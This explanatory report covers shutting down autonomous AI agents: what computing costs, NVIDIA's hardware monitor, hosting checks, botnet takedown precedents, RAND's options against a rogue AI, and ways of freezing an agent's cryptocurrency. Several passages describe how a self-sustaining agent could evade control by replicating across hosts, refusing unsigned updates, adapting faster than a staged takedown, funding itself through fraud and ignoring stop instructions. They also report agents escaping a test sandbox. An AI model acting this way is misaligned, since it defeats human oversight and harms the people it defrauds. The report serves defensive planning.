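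Other projects have more obvious weak points. Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the researcher Andy Ayrey, received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, but it reached its audience through an account that X could suspend. *From wallet to company*, in which the company EigenCloud promotes such agents, describes a hypothetical one that runs a newsletter and pays its own bills. The companies that sell it hosting and access to AI models could cut it off.

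### What it costs to keep a model running

Hyperdimensional calls the cost of computing the only built-in limit on how far AI agents can multiply. To support itself, an agent must satisfy

income ≥ model + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts.

Qu and colleagues cite MiniMax M2.5, a model that can cost about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. They also cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If it had used the model continuously at that price, it would have had about $32 left. Even with no other costs, it would need more than five weeks to save enough to run a second copy for one week.

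An agent that runs its own copy of a model may pay much more. Suppose a downloadable model has 230 billion parameters, each stored in one byte. Its weights would take up 230 GB, nearly filling three graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each. A fourth would leave memory for the model's computations. Specialist hosts charged roughly $2.50 an hour per processor in 2025, so the agent would pay about $10 an hour.

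The table shows how long the $12,000 from the purchasing agent's credit fraud would last if the agent spent it only on its model.

| How the agent runs its model | Cost per week | How long $12,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Paid service at $1 an hour | $168 | 71 weeks |
| Own copy on four rented processors | $1,680 | 7 weeks |
| 100 agents, each using the paid service | $16,800 | 5 days |

Having to pay for computing limits how many agents can run at once, but a single agent with stolen money may run for more than a year before the cost stops it. Several sub-agents can also weaken the limit by sharing the same rented processors until those are fully busy.

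An agent may not earn enough from honest work to pay for its computers and model access. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent succeeded on only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects. Models have improved a lot since then, but other agents would compete for the same jobs and push down prices. Hyperdimensional predicts that many self-sovereign agents will turn to crime because it sometimes pays better.

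Running out of money may not stop an agent permanently. Hu and Fangting describe agents on a blockchain that freeze when they can't pay for the next transaction. Anyone can revive them by sending money, even decades later. An ordinary hosting company usually deletes a server some time after the customer stops paying, so reviving the purchasing agent would then require a copy stored elsewhere.

### Monitoring built into the hardware

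In September 2026, the chip company NVIDIA launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which is meant to stop agents faster than people can. One part, OpenShell, runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with rules about what the agent may do. The other, Sentry, monitors the agent from a separate processor that handles the server's network traffic.

NVIDIA (2026) says that in some of its systems this second processor sits on the only path between the agent's computer and the model. Sentry could therefore cut the agent off from its model even if the agent had taken over its computer. Bomey (2026) reports in *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"* that the system covers agents running on NVIDIA's Vera processors. Uko (2026) reports in *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* that more than 100 industry partners are involved.

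TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. This is plausible, because those agents left the environment they were supposed to stay in. But OpenAI would have had to use the platform for those tests, and it had left its existing monitors off.

The platform would do less about the purchasing agent's fraud. Buying parts is the agent's job, so a fraudulent order might not break any rule. The company also chooses where to run the agent and sets its rules, so a fraudulent owner could allow everything.

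### Customer checks and hosts' legal duties

Cloud hosts could make agents easier to trace by verifying who rents their machines. Hyperdimensional argues that nobody should be able to rent large-scale computing anonymously, though people should still be able to speak anonymously online. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report those training certain large AI models. The proposal didn't cover domestic customers. Verifying a customer's identity also doesn't show what the customer's agent is doing.

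A rule for large-scale computing might also not cover the purchasing agent, whose harness needs only a small, cheap server because the model runs elsewhere. Even the four graphics processors in the cost example might fall below the threshold. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated purchasing, which could reveal an agent that keeps renting new servers even if each is small.

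The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to accept reports of illegal content and decide on them in a timely way. A host that knows about illegal activity or content and fails to act promptly can lose its protection from liability. The act sets no general deadline in hours. It deals mainly with material that customers store or publish, so it is less clear how it applies to a program that sends fraudulent orders.

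### Switching off the purchasing agent

If the company cooperates, it should first disable its access key for the AI model. If all 50 sub-agents use this key, they immediately lose the ability to plan, including any on machines the company has forgotten. The company should then suspend the server, save its disk and ask the model provider whether requests using the old key are still arriving. Such requests would mean that a sub-agent is still running or that someone is running a copy of the software.

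If the company has disappeared, the sellers should report the agent to the host and the model provider. The host can contact its customer, but an emailed reply doesn't prove that a person is in charge, because the agent may have access to the company's email. Speaking by phone with the person named on the account would be better evidence. If nobody answers and the orders continue, the host can suspend the server, even if the company has paid months of rent in advance.

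The model provider may need less persuading than the host, because it can read the agent's requests. If it closes the account, the agent can't plan while the host considers the complaint. If the agent runs its own model on a rented machine, the sellers have to convince the host. A sealed processor would make that harder, because the host couldn't check the complaint against the agent's records.

If copies are running at several hosts, the sellers have to report each one separately. Those hosts know they have a customer, but software spread across hijacked machines is harder to remove because the owners may not know it is there.

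## What botnet takedowns show about stopping distributed software

A botnet is a network of computers infected with malicious software that lets one party control them remotely. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal bank logins and flood websites with traffic. The computers' owners usually don't know about the software, and the person who could switch it off doesn't want to. That makes botnets the closest precedent for an agent that has copied itself to many machines and has no cooperative operator.

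### The steps of a takedown

Investigators first map the botnet by studying a copy of the malware and counting the machines that run it. They then seize the servers that send those machines instructions, or redirect the machines to a server of their own. Sometimes they can send a command that removes the malware. They also warn the owners of the infected machines and try to arrest the botnet's operators.

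| Step | Effect on the botnet | Legal authority in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Map the network | None yet | None to study the malware; usually a court order for police to record which machines are contacting a server |
| Seize or redirect servers and domains | Machines stop receiving the criminals' instructions | A seizure warrant or a civil injunction |
| Send a removal command | Malware disappears from machines that receive it | A search warrant, because police are changing other people's computers |
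| Notify victims | Owners can clean and protect their machines | Usually no warrant, though a court may need to let police share the addresses |
| Arrest the operators | Fewer people are left to rebuild it | Criminal charges, an arrest warrant and, for suspects abroad, extradition |

A US judge could once authorise most searches only within the judge's own district, which was impractical for a botnet. Since December 2016, one judge can authorise remote searches of hacked computers spread across five or more districts. Other countries don't have to recognise that warrant, so large takedowns usually involve several police forces, each acting under its own country's law.

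Companies have fewer powers. They can close accounts under their own terms of service or ask a court for an injunction, but anti-hacking laws generally forbid them from changing software on someone else's computer without permission.

### Cutting off the commands

GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole bank logins, had infected between 500,000 and a million computers by 2014. The FBI estimated the losses at more than $100 million. The infected computers passed commands to each other (peer-to-peer), so police couldn't stop the botnet by seizing a central server.

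The disruption began on 30 May 2014, after months of preparation, according to *GameOver* (2014), an account by CrowdStrike, a security company that took part. Court orders allowed the authorities to redirect the infected computers to substitute servers. The FBI could also record the computers' addresses and share them so that others could warn the owners. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*, the FBI did not look at the contents of anyone's computer.

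In July, the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that all or nearly all of the active infected computers were communicating only with the substitute server. But its *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reports that the number of infections had fallen by just 31%. So about seven in ten computers still had the malware, although the criminals could no longer direct it.

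The criminals released a new version about six weeks after the takedown began. It had to infect computers from scratch, and the original network never recovered. The United States charged the alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, but he remained in Russia, out of reach of American police.

Sality, another peer-to-peer botnet, lasted much longer. It first appeared in 2003 and at its peak gave its operator access to as many as a million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike and authorities in four countries cut off the roughly 15,000 machines that remained.

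CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that each machine infected with Sality kept a list of others and accepted new ones without checking who ran them, so defenders could join the network and gradually replace the operator's machines on those lists with their own. The operator couldn't easily fix this weakness, because Sality spread by attaching itself to program files and had no way to update that part of its code.

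The takedown did not remove malware that Sality had already installed. For eight years, Sality had mainly installed a program that replaced copied cryptocurrency addresses with the operator's own, so some victims could still lose money until they cleaned their computers. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) reports that the authorities announced no arrests and that the operator might try to rebuild.

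### Removing malware from other people's computers

The Emotet malware spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the computers it infected, about 1.6 million in the ten months before its takedown. In January 2021, police in eight countries took control of several hundred of its servers. They used Emotet's own update system to deliver a file made by Germany's federal police, which cut each computer off from the criminals and then removed Emotet on 25 April. The three-month delay gave owners time to look for anything else Emotet had installed.

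Emotet returned in November, less than ten months after the takedown, when a different botnet, TrickBot, installed new copies of Emotet on computers it already controlled. Police had removed Emotet almost everywhere, but its operators still had business partners who could distribute it again.

The FBI used a similar method against Qakbot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. From 25 August 2023, it redirected Qakbot's traffic through its own servers and instructed the infected computers to download an uninstaller (Krebs on Security, 2023). A search warrant authorised this, according to Courthouse News. In May 2023, the US government had similarly used court orders to remove Snake, malware linked to Russian intelligence.

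The FBI limited its uninstaller to what Qakbot's operators had installed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. It left other malware in place and did not read or change the computer owners' information. These limits protected the owners' privacy, but a computer could still be running ransomware that had arrived through Qakbot.

The authorities also seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, equal to about 15% of the roughly $58 million in fees that Qakbot's administrators had received from ransom payments between October 2021 and April 2023. The authorities announced no arrests, and a new version of Qakbot appeared in December, less than four months after the takedown.

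Removal can also leave the malware's code in circulation. In early 2024, the FBI used a court order to remove Moobot from hundreds of internet routers and block remote access to them. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) describes an exposed server containing Moobot's source code and records of active attacks more than two years later. Anyone who copied that code could use it to start another botnet.

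Police sometimes clean the machines that spread malware instead of every computer it infects. In November 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* that investigators had removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers, including hacked websites. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infected machines, is helping internet providers find and warn the remaining victims.

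### Instructions that nobody can delete

Glupteba had infected about a million Windows computers when Google acted against it in December 2021. Google and its partners took down servers and domains, and Google filed a lawsuit in New York against two Russian men. But if Glupteba's usual servers stopped responding, the infected computers searched the Bitcoin blockchain for transactions from particular wallets and got the address of a new server from those transactions.

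Nobody could erase those transactions, and the operators could publish another address by paying a transaction fee. Google later reported that the number of infected computers had fallen by 78%, but researchers found a new campaign that had begun in June 2022, six months after the takedown. Kimwolf's operators later used names on Ethereum for the same purpose.

The operators of Glassworm, a botnet that targeted software developers, went further and used four channels. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) identifies these as notes in transactions on the Solana blockchain, a peer-to-peer file-sharing network, the titles of Google Calendar events, and ordinary rented servers. On 26 May 2026, CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver disrupted all four at once, because the operators could have used any remaining channel to direct the infected computers to a replacement server.

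CrowdStrike reports that the infected computers now contact a server it controls. It doesn't explain in its account how the team dealt with the Solana records, so other defenders can't tell whether the same approach would work against a different botnet.

The legal basis is also unclear. When TechCrunch asked about it, a CrowdStrike spokesperson declined to add anything to the company's blog post, according to *Crowdstrike & Google Collaboration* (2026). The post praises operations that succeed "without requiring years of judicial process". Speed is an advantage, but a business cut off by mistake would have no court order to challenge.

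### Aisuru and Kimwolf

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together, the botnets had hijacked more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, webcams and routers. Some of their attacks flooded targets with data at a record rate of about 30 terabits a second.

American investigators used warrants to seize domains and virtual servers, with help from 20 companies and non-profits. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes the aim as disrupting the botnets' communications. It doesn't mention removing malware from the devices, whose owners may never have known that their webcams or routers were infected.

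Kimwolf's developers had already changed the malware in response to takedowns in December 2025, and Unit 42 found the new variant on 3 February. The man arrested in May is accused of building Kimwolf as well as running it, Krebs on Security (2026) reported.

In August 2025, US authorities disrupted Aisuru's rival botnet, RapperBot, and charged its alleged administrator. Aisuru then expanded quickly to fill the gap, according to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets*. Millions of poorly protected devices were still online for another group to hijack.

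The supply of such devices hasn't run out. *Google Dismantles XCPE Botnet Enrolled in 1.3 Million Boxes* (Hunt, 2026) reports another action in November against a botnet of television set-top boxes. *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026) found that police work had reduced the number of attacks that flood websites with traffic, but the remaining attacks were stronger.

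### How long the botnets stayed down

| Botnet and takedown | Machines | Method | Arrests | Time until a return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus, May 2014 | 500,000 to 1 million | Redirected machines to substitute servers | None; alleged leader charged | About six weeks, as a new and smaller botnet |
| Kelihos, April 2017 | Tens of thousands | Redirected machines and arrested the operator | The operator | No known return |
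| Emotet, January 2021 | About 1.6 million | Seized servers and sent a removal file | Two people in Ukraine | Under ten months |
| Glupteba, December 2021 | About 1 million | Took down servers and domains; lawsuit | None | Six months |
| Qakbot, August 2023 | More than 700,000 | Redirected machines and sent an uninstaller | None at the time | Under four months |
| Kimwolf, March 2026 | Part of a group of more than 3 million | Seized servers and domains | Alleged operator, two months later | None; a new version was already running |
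| Sality, August 2026 | More than 15,000 | Redirected machines and took down domains | None | Too recent to judge |

Leaving out Sality, five of these six botnets were active again in some form within a year. These are well-known cases, so the proportion may differ for smaller botnets. A botnet's return doesn't mean the takedown failed. Qakbot's first new campaign was small, and GameOver Zeus's operators lost a network that had taken years to build.

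The Kelihos botnet is the best evidence for the value of an arrest. Its operator, Pyotr Levashov, had already run two others, Storm and Waledac, according to CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet*. Security researchers shut down successive versions of Kelihos, and in 2013 one of them disabled the third version live at a conference (Vulners, 2013). Kelihos came back again and disappeared only after Spanish police arrested Levashov in 2017.

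An arrest may be less effective when several people know how to run the botnet. The two arrests in Ukraine did not prevent Emotet's return. Removing one operator can also leave more machines for a competitor, as RapperBot's case shows.

The botnets that returned usually had some way to recover. Emotet had computers infected with TrickBot, Glupteba had a backup channel through Bitcoin transactions, and Kimwolf had a new version. Qakbot's operators still had their code and probably most of their money. A lasting takedown therefore has to reach the people, money and backup channels behind a botnet as well as the infected machines.

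### What carries over to agents

An agent needs far more computing power than a bot. The malware on a television box can be tiny because it mainly sends traffic on command. A cheap box might have 2 GB of memory, so just holding a 230 GB AI model in memory would take 115 of them, and running it across home internet connections would be extremely slow. Smaller models can run on an ordinary computer, but they are less capable.

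Criminals could put an agent's harness on hijacked devices and have it send requests to a model hosted elsewhere. The model provider could cut off every copy that shared an account, much as police stop a botnet by seizing its command server. Hijacked cloud servers are a bigger worry, because some have the graphics processors that a large model needs. But heavy use of those processors would show up on the owner's bill.

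Responders would have to remove an agent or cut off its model, because the agent can keep working without outside instructions even if they redirect its communications.

Police could remove Emotet and Qakbot because the infected computers accepted files from whoever controlled each botnet's servers. An agent may have no such update channel, or may accept only updates that its owner has signed. Agents that recognise each other by their DIDs could also keep out uninvited members like the one that defeated Sality. Responders might place an instruction to stop in something the agent reads, but they couldn't rely on the agent to obey.

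An agent might also adapt faster than a botnet. Sality's communication system stayed the same for 20 years, which gave defenders plenty of time to study it. Kimwolf's developers responded to the December takedowns within about two months. An agent that can write software might change its code and move to new servers within hours, so a staged takedown would give it time to recover.

Suppose copies of the purchasing agent are running at ten hosting companies. If nine suspend their servers at noon and the tenth waits until the next day, the remaining copy has all night to rent replacements. Responders would do better to find all ten first, as CrowdStrike and its partners did with Glassworm's four channels, and then ask every host and the model provider to act at the same time. But the fraud would continue while they prepare.

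Stopping an agent is more urgent if it has a wallet, because it can rent new servers without an operator, whereas a botnet's operators have to spend their own proceeds to rebuild. Seizing 15% of the agent's money, or even half, might not delay it much.

The law is also different when an agent runs on machines that its operator rents. Botnet victims generally want the police to remove the malware, but a customer who pays for a server has a right to use it and may object. The US rule that allows one warrant to cover searches of many hacked computers applies to machines that someone has damaged without permission, so it would probably not cover lawfully rented servers. Another part of the rule covers computers whose location someone has hidden by technical means. Responders may not need either part of the rule, because a lawful host can suspend its customer under their contract.

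A self-sovereign agent would have no operator to arrest, so responders couldn't repeat what worked against Kelihos. But there might also be nobody to rebuild the agent once responders had removed every copy. They would have to be sure that they had found all the copies, including backups, and that nobody else had kept the code and wanted to run it.

### Measures against an AI that has spread worldwide

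If an AI had spread to machines around the world and threatened large numbers of people, governments might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for RAND, examines three that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice: shutting down the internet, setting off nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics, and releasing other AI tools to fight the rogue one.

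The internet has no single off switch. The US government could try to shut it down by having the largest networks stop announcing the routes that data can take, but it would need control of nearly all these networks at once, and most are probably based abroad. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks that it controlled.

Disabling the top level of the domain name system looks more feasible, because nine of the 12 organisations that run it are headquartered in the United States. But saved records would keep many names working for about a day. An AI could also use numeric addresses instead, since domain names exist mainly for people's convenience.

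Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. The AI could still communicate through satellites, private cables and connections within countries.

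Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove it without using the internet, while banks, traffic control, emergency services and other essential systems were disrupted.

A nuclear explosion far above the ground produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which can create damaging voltages in electronics over a wide area. The strongest effects would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land with those effects would take roughly 150 explosions. Buildings would weaken the pulse, and the large computing centres that matter most to an AI might be especially well shielded. Vermeer thinks nobody could know how much damage the pulse would do without setting one off.

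The pulse could also destroy the power grids and communications people would need to fight the AI, while the AI recovered from backups. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the method may not be viable.

One version of the third option would use "digital vermin", AI tools that copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. They might not work against a more capable AI, and a built-in off switch would give it a way to disable them.

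"Hunter/killer AI" would instead find the rogue AI and delete it. To succeed, such a tool might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. It would have an advantage in computing power, because its makers could give it whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI had to take whatever it could find. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options, but still highly speculative.

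Vermeer deliberately left slower, cooperative and more local measures out of the paper, so it doesn't show that a widespread AI would be unstoppable. The paper recommends preventing such a crisis and agreeing on plans with other countries in advance, so that many governments could act quickly within their own territory. If they knew which computers the AI was using, they could cut the power to a group of data centres or a region, which would do less damage than a nuclear electromagnetic pulse.

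## Freezing an agent's money and contracts on a blockchain

The purchasing agent's wallet still works after the agent has lost its credentials, domain and server. Anyone with the key can spend the money in it, so responders also need to deal with the wallet.

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep together. Their owners, called validators (or miners on some chains), agree on which transactions to add. The design is meant to stop anyone from blocking or reversing a payment, but people have found several ways to do both.

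| What they do | Who decides | How many must agree | How fast it has worked | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklist a token holder | The company that issues the token | One company | 37 minutes | Ether, bitcoin and other coins without an issuer |
| Pause a contract | Whoever the contract's code names | Often one key or a small group | Under half an hour | Money that has already left the contract |
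| Use an emergency council | On the Arbitrum network, 12 elected members | Nine | Under four hours in one case, about two days in another | Coins on other chains |
| Refuse a wallet's transactions | Validators | On the Sui blockchain, more than a third of the voting power | A little over two hours | Coins that have already left the chain |
| Halt the chain | Validators | Usually more than a third of the voting power | About four hours | Coins that have already left the chain |
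| Undo a theft by changing the record | Miners or validators, and the users who choose which version to follow | A large majority | Less than a day in 2010, 33 days in 2016 | A minority that keeps the old version |

### The issuer's blacklist

A stablecoin is a program on a blockchain that keeps a table of balances. When the purchasing agent pays a seller 500 tokens, the program subtracts 500 from the agent's row and adds it to the seller's. The two largest stablecoins, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, check whether the sender is on a blacklist that only the issuer can edit before they move any tokens. Tether can also destroy the tokens at a blacklisted address and issue new ones to the victim.

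Nobody can freeze ether this way. The chain's own software keeps the balances, and no company has a list that it must check.

A blacklist can also be slow to take effect. Tether requires more than one signature for a freeze, and on some chains it has proposed the freeze in one public transaction and confirmed it in another. A thief who watches for the proposal can move the money before the confirmation. In 2025, the compliance company AMLBot calculated that wallet owners had moved about $78 million in this gap since 2017.

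### How much of the Binance theft anyone could freeze

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.36 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance across ten blockchains, most of it within about 20 minutes. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) attributes the theft to a North Korean group. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) lists the freezes that followed, using TRM Labs' figures.

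| Who acted | What they froze | Time after the main theft |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 971 million USDT, and about 1.77 billion in all | 37 minutes for the first freeze |
| Circle | 823 million USDC | 40 minutes |
| Ripple | 40.5 million of its dollar token, RLUSD | 1 hour 37 minutes |
| World Liberty Financial | 27.8 million of its dollar token, USD1 | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| Arbitrum's Security Council | 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, together worth about $30 million | 3 hours 44 minutes |

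Within about four hours, these organisations had frozen roughly $2.7 billion, or 42% of the stolen money. The next day, Binance counted about $3 billion frozen, which EconoTimes' *Binance Says Partners Froze About $3 Billion in Stolen Assets After Hack* (2026) attributes to the combined work of Binance's partners.

The thieves kept about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which no issuer could freeze. Ripple froze its dollar token but could not freeze $296 million of XRP, the older coin associated with the company. When thieves took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, almost all of it was ether, and companies froze only about 3% in the following weeks. Novaknown concludes that the difference between the two thefts came from the kind of coins stolen, not from a better response.

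The thieves sold about 325 million USDT for 122,300 ether because Tether could freeze the USDT. They paid roughly $2,650 per ether when the market price was at most $2,350, losing more than a tenth of the money. The purchasing agent could make the same exchange much more cheaply, because a trade of $10,000 hardly affects the price.

Shared pools are another obstacle. The thieves put 300 million USDT into JustLend, a lending platform where many customers' deposits sit at one address. Blacklisting that address would freeze everyone's deposits.

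Issuers can also freeze the wrong people's money. In *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, Daodu (2026) points out that the hackers did not own all the wallets the issuers targeted, and that stolen coins passing through someone's wallet could put that person's stablecoins at risk.

Freezing money does not return it. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic had counted $2.85 billion frozen or seized by 20 November. One independent investigator estimated that about $32 million, or 0.5% of the theft, had been recovered, but this was the money on Arbitrum, which Binance had not yet received. Meanwhile, the thieves had moved 488,000 ether in four days and begun converting some of it to bitcoin.

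On 18 November, Binance obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion from a court in Abu Dhabi. The order covers about 26,000 blockchain addresses, and Binance can serve it by sending a message to each one. It gives exchanges a legal reason to hold any stolen coins that reach them, but it can't disable a private wallet.

### Pausing a contract

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs when someone sends it a valid transaction. Its developers can include a pause function, which makes the contract reject most transactions until someone with the right key unpauses it. The key may belong to one person, a group that must sign together, or an automatic monitor.

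Pausing works quickly because few people need to agree. On 22 May 2025, a thief began draining Cetus, a large exchange that ran as contracts on the Sui blockchain. Its team disabled the main pools within half an hour, by Cetus's own account, but the thief had already taken about $223 million.

Some developers make the pause key expire so that customers don't have to trust them forever. In November 2025, an attacker drained more than $100 million from pools on Balancer, another exchange. An automatic monitor paused the newer pools within about 20 minutes, but nobody could pause the older ones because the period for doing so had ended.

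A pause usually stops honest customers too. After the Binance theft, the thieves deposited 60 million USDT with the lending platform Aave and borrowed about 19,760 ether against it. The borrowed ether was already gone when Aave froze the affected markets. The freeze kept the thieves from borrowing more there but also restricted everyone else who used those markets.

### An emergency council that can move anyone's coins

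Arbitrum is a network that runs on top of Ethereum and handles transactions more cheaply. Its token holders elect a Security Council of 12 people, and any nine of them can replace the network's core contracts immediately.

In April 2026, a thief stole tokens worth about $292 million from KelpDAO, a service for investing ether, and left some of the proceeds on Arbitrum. About two days later, the council froze 30,766 ether worth $71 million there. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that law enforcement had given Arbitrum information about who the thief was.

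Since ether has no blacklist, the council had to take the coins. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how:

1. The council upgraded the contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum, adding a function that could impersonate any sender.
2. It used the function to send a transaction that appeared to come from the thief's address and moved the ether to a new one.
3. It restored the original contract. All three steps happened in a single operation, so nobody else could use the function in between.

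The council used a similar method after the Binance theft and took less than four hours. Its speed varies with the task. In October 2025, it finished an urgent software repair about two hours after the Arbitrum Foundation asked for it, according to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). Another repair, in May 2026, took almost three days.

Returning the coins takes much longer, because only a vote of Arbitrum's token holders can release them. Binance asked for one on 5 November. According to 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Binance expected the discussion, preliminary poll and binding vote to take about 49 days in total. Binance promised to cover, without limit, any legal costs or damages that the council's members and Arbitrum's developers might face. It also agreed to stop if a court forbade the transfer.

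By 2 December, holders of 160.6 million tokens had voted in favour, more than the 150 million needed for a valid vote. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that voting would close on 4 December, followed by a delay of at least 18 days. Binance therefore can't receive the coins before 22 December, 53 days after the freeze.

### When validators ignore a wallet

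Cetus's customers got most of their money back because Sui's validators intervened. The thief moved about $60 million to Ethereum, but the other $162 million was still on Sui when validators began refusing every transaction from the thief's two addresses. A little over two hours after the attack began, enough of them had joined to freeze the money.

Such a freeze is fairly easy on Sui, where validators vote in proportion to their stake, meaning the coins they and their supporters have locked up. A transaction needs signatures from validators with more than two thirds of the stake, so those with just over a third can block it by not signing.

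The validators could keep the thief from moving the coins, but returning them required a change to Sui's software. Without needing the thief's signature, the change let two prepared transactions move the coins into a wallet that Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security company would control together. Validators with 90.9% of the stake had approved the change by 29 May, a week after the theft.

Ethereum is much harder to block in this way because validators take turns adding a block of transactions, normally every 12 seconds. A transaction gets through as soon as one willing validator has a turn. If a share c of validators ignore the agent's wallet, its average wait is

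12 seconds ÷ (1 − c).

If half of the validators ignore the agent's transactions, the agent waits 24 seconds. If 99% ignore them, it waits 20 minutes, so the transactions are delayed but not stopped. A majority could go further and reject any block that included the agent's transactions. That would be an attack on the validators who produced those blocks, and thousands of validators seem unlikely to organise one over a few unpaid invoices.

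### Halting a chain or changing its record

Validators can also stop the whole chain. In October 2022, an attacker exploited a program that connects BNB Chain with another network and created two million BNB, worth about $570 million. The developers contacted the chain's validators, of which only 26 were active, and got them to halt it after about four hours. Coins worth more than $100 million had already left the chain, but the rest were stuck there. Nobody could make a payment on the chain until the validators restarted it the next morning with software that blocked the attacker's address.

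Undoing a transaction that the chain has already accepted is more drastic. In August 2010, someone exploited an error in Bitcoin's software to create 184 billion bitcoins, although the total is supposed to be limited to 21 million. Developers published a fix within hours, and miners built a new chain starting from just before the faulty block. Within a day the new chain had overtaken the old one, which eliminated the extra coins.

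Few people used Bitcoin then, but a rewrite today would also erase thousands of honest payments, some for goods that sellers had already shipped. The foundation behind Flow, a smaller blockchain, proposed to rewind it after a theft of about $3.9 million in December 2025, but dropped the plan when companies that move coins between chains objected.

The best-known reversal, after the 2016 theft from The DAO, avoided this problem by changing balances and leaving the old transactions in place. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum. By May 2016, it had raised about 12 million ether, worth around $150 million and about 14% of all ether in existence. The contract sent out money before updating the balance, so one withdrawal could trigger another repeatedly. On 17 June, an attacker used this flaw to take about 3.6 million ether.

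The fund's rules kept the stolen ether in a separate contract for several weeks, which gave everyone time to respond. Developers first suggested that miners refuse any transaction that would move it. They gave this up when researchers noticed that an attacker could flood miners with transactions that took a lot of computation to check but incurred no fee because miners would reject them.

They instead wrote a new version of Ethereum's software that moved the ether to a contract from which The DAO's investors could withdraw it. In an informal poll, 87% of the votes, weighted by ether, supported the change, though the voters held only about 5% of all ether. The new version took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft, and miners with about 85% of the computing power adopted it.

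The others kept running the old version. Their chain, Ethereum Classic, still exists, and the attacker kept the stolen coins on it. The majority could decide what happened only on its own chain.

Ethereum reversed a theft in 2016 but has not reversed one since, even though some have been much larger. At the time, a seventh of all ether was at stake, the network was a year old, and the thief could not move the stolen coins. A theft of $12,000 by an agent would meet none of these conditions.

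### Tornado Cash, a contract that nobody could change

Tornado Cash is a set of contracts for hiding where cryptocurrency came from. Many people deposit the same amount, such as ten ether, and each can later withdraw it to a new address. A cryptographic proof shows that the person withdrawing made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. In May 2020, Tornado Cash's developers gave up control of the main contracts, which have no pause function and no owner.

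On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, accusing its users of laundering more than $7 billion. The sanctions barred Americans from using it. Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC held in Tornado Cash's contracts, the code-sharing site GitHub removed the project's source code, and two large companies that connect apps to Ethereum blocked requests to Tornado Cash. By November 2022, about 79% of new Ethereum blocks came through services that left out transactions with sanctioned addresses.

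The contracts kept working. A transaction excluded from 79% of blocks would wait about a minute on average. But many people avoided the contracts, and the analysis firm Chainalysis found that deposits fell by about two thirds in the month after the sanctions. Pressure on the companies and people around a contract can greatly reduce its use without changing its code.

Six users sued, and in November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The court reasoned that the law let the Treasury block foreigners' "property", and that nobody can own a contract that nobody can control or keep others from using. The ruling covered only the contracts that nobody could alter. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025.

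The people behind the software had no such protection. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two more serious charges. Even if an agent's contract were similarly out of a court's reach, the court could still act against the person who wrote or profited from it.

### Do these powers betray the purpose of a blockchain?

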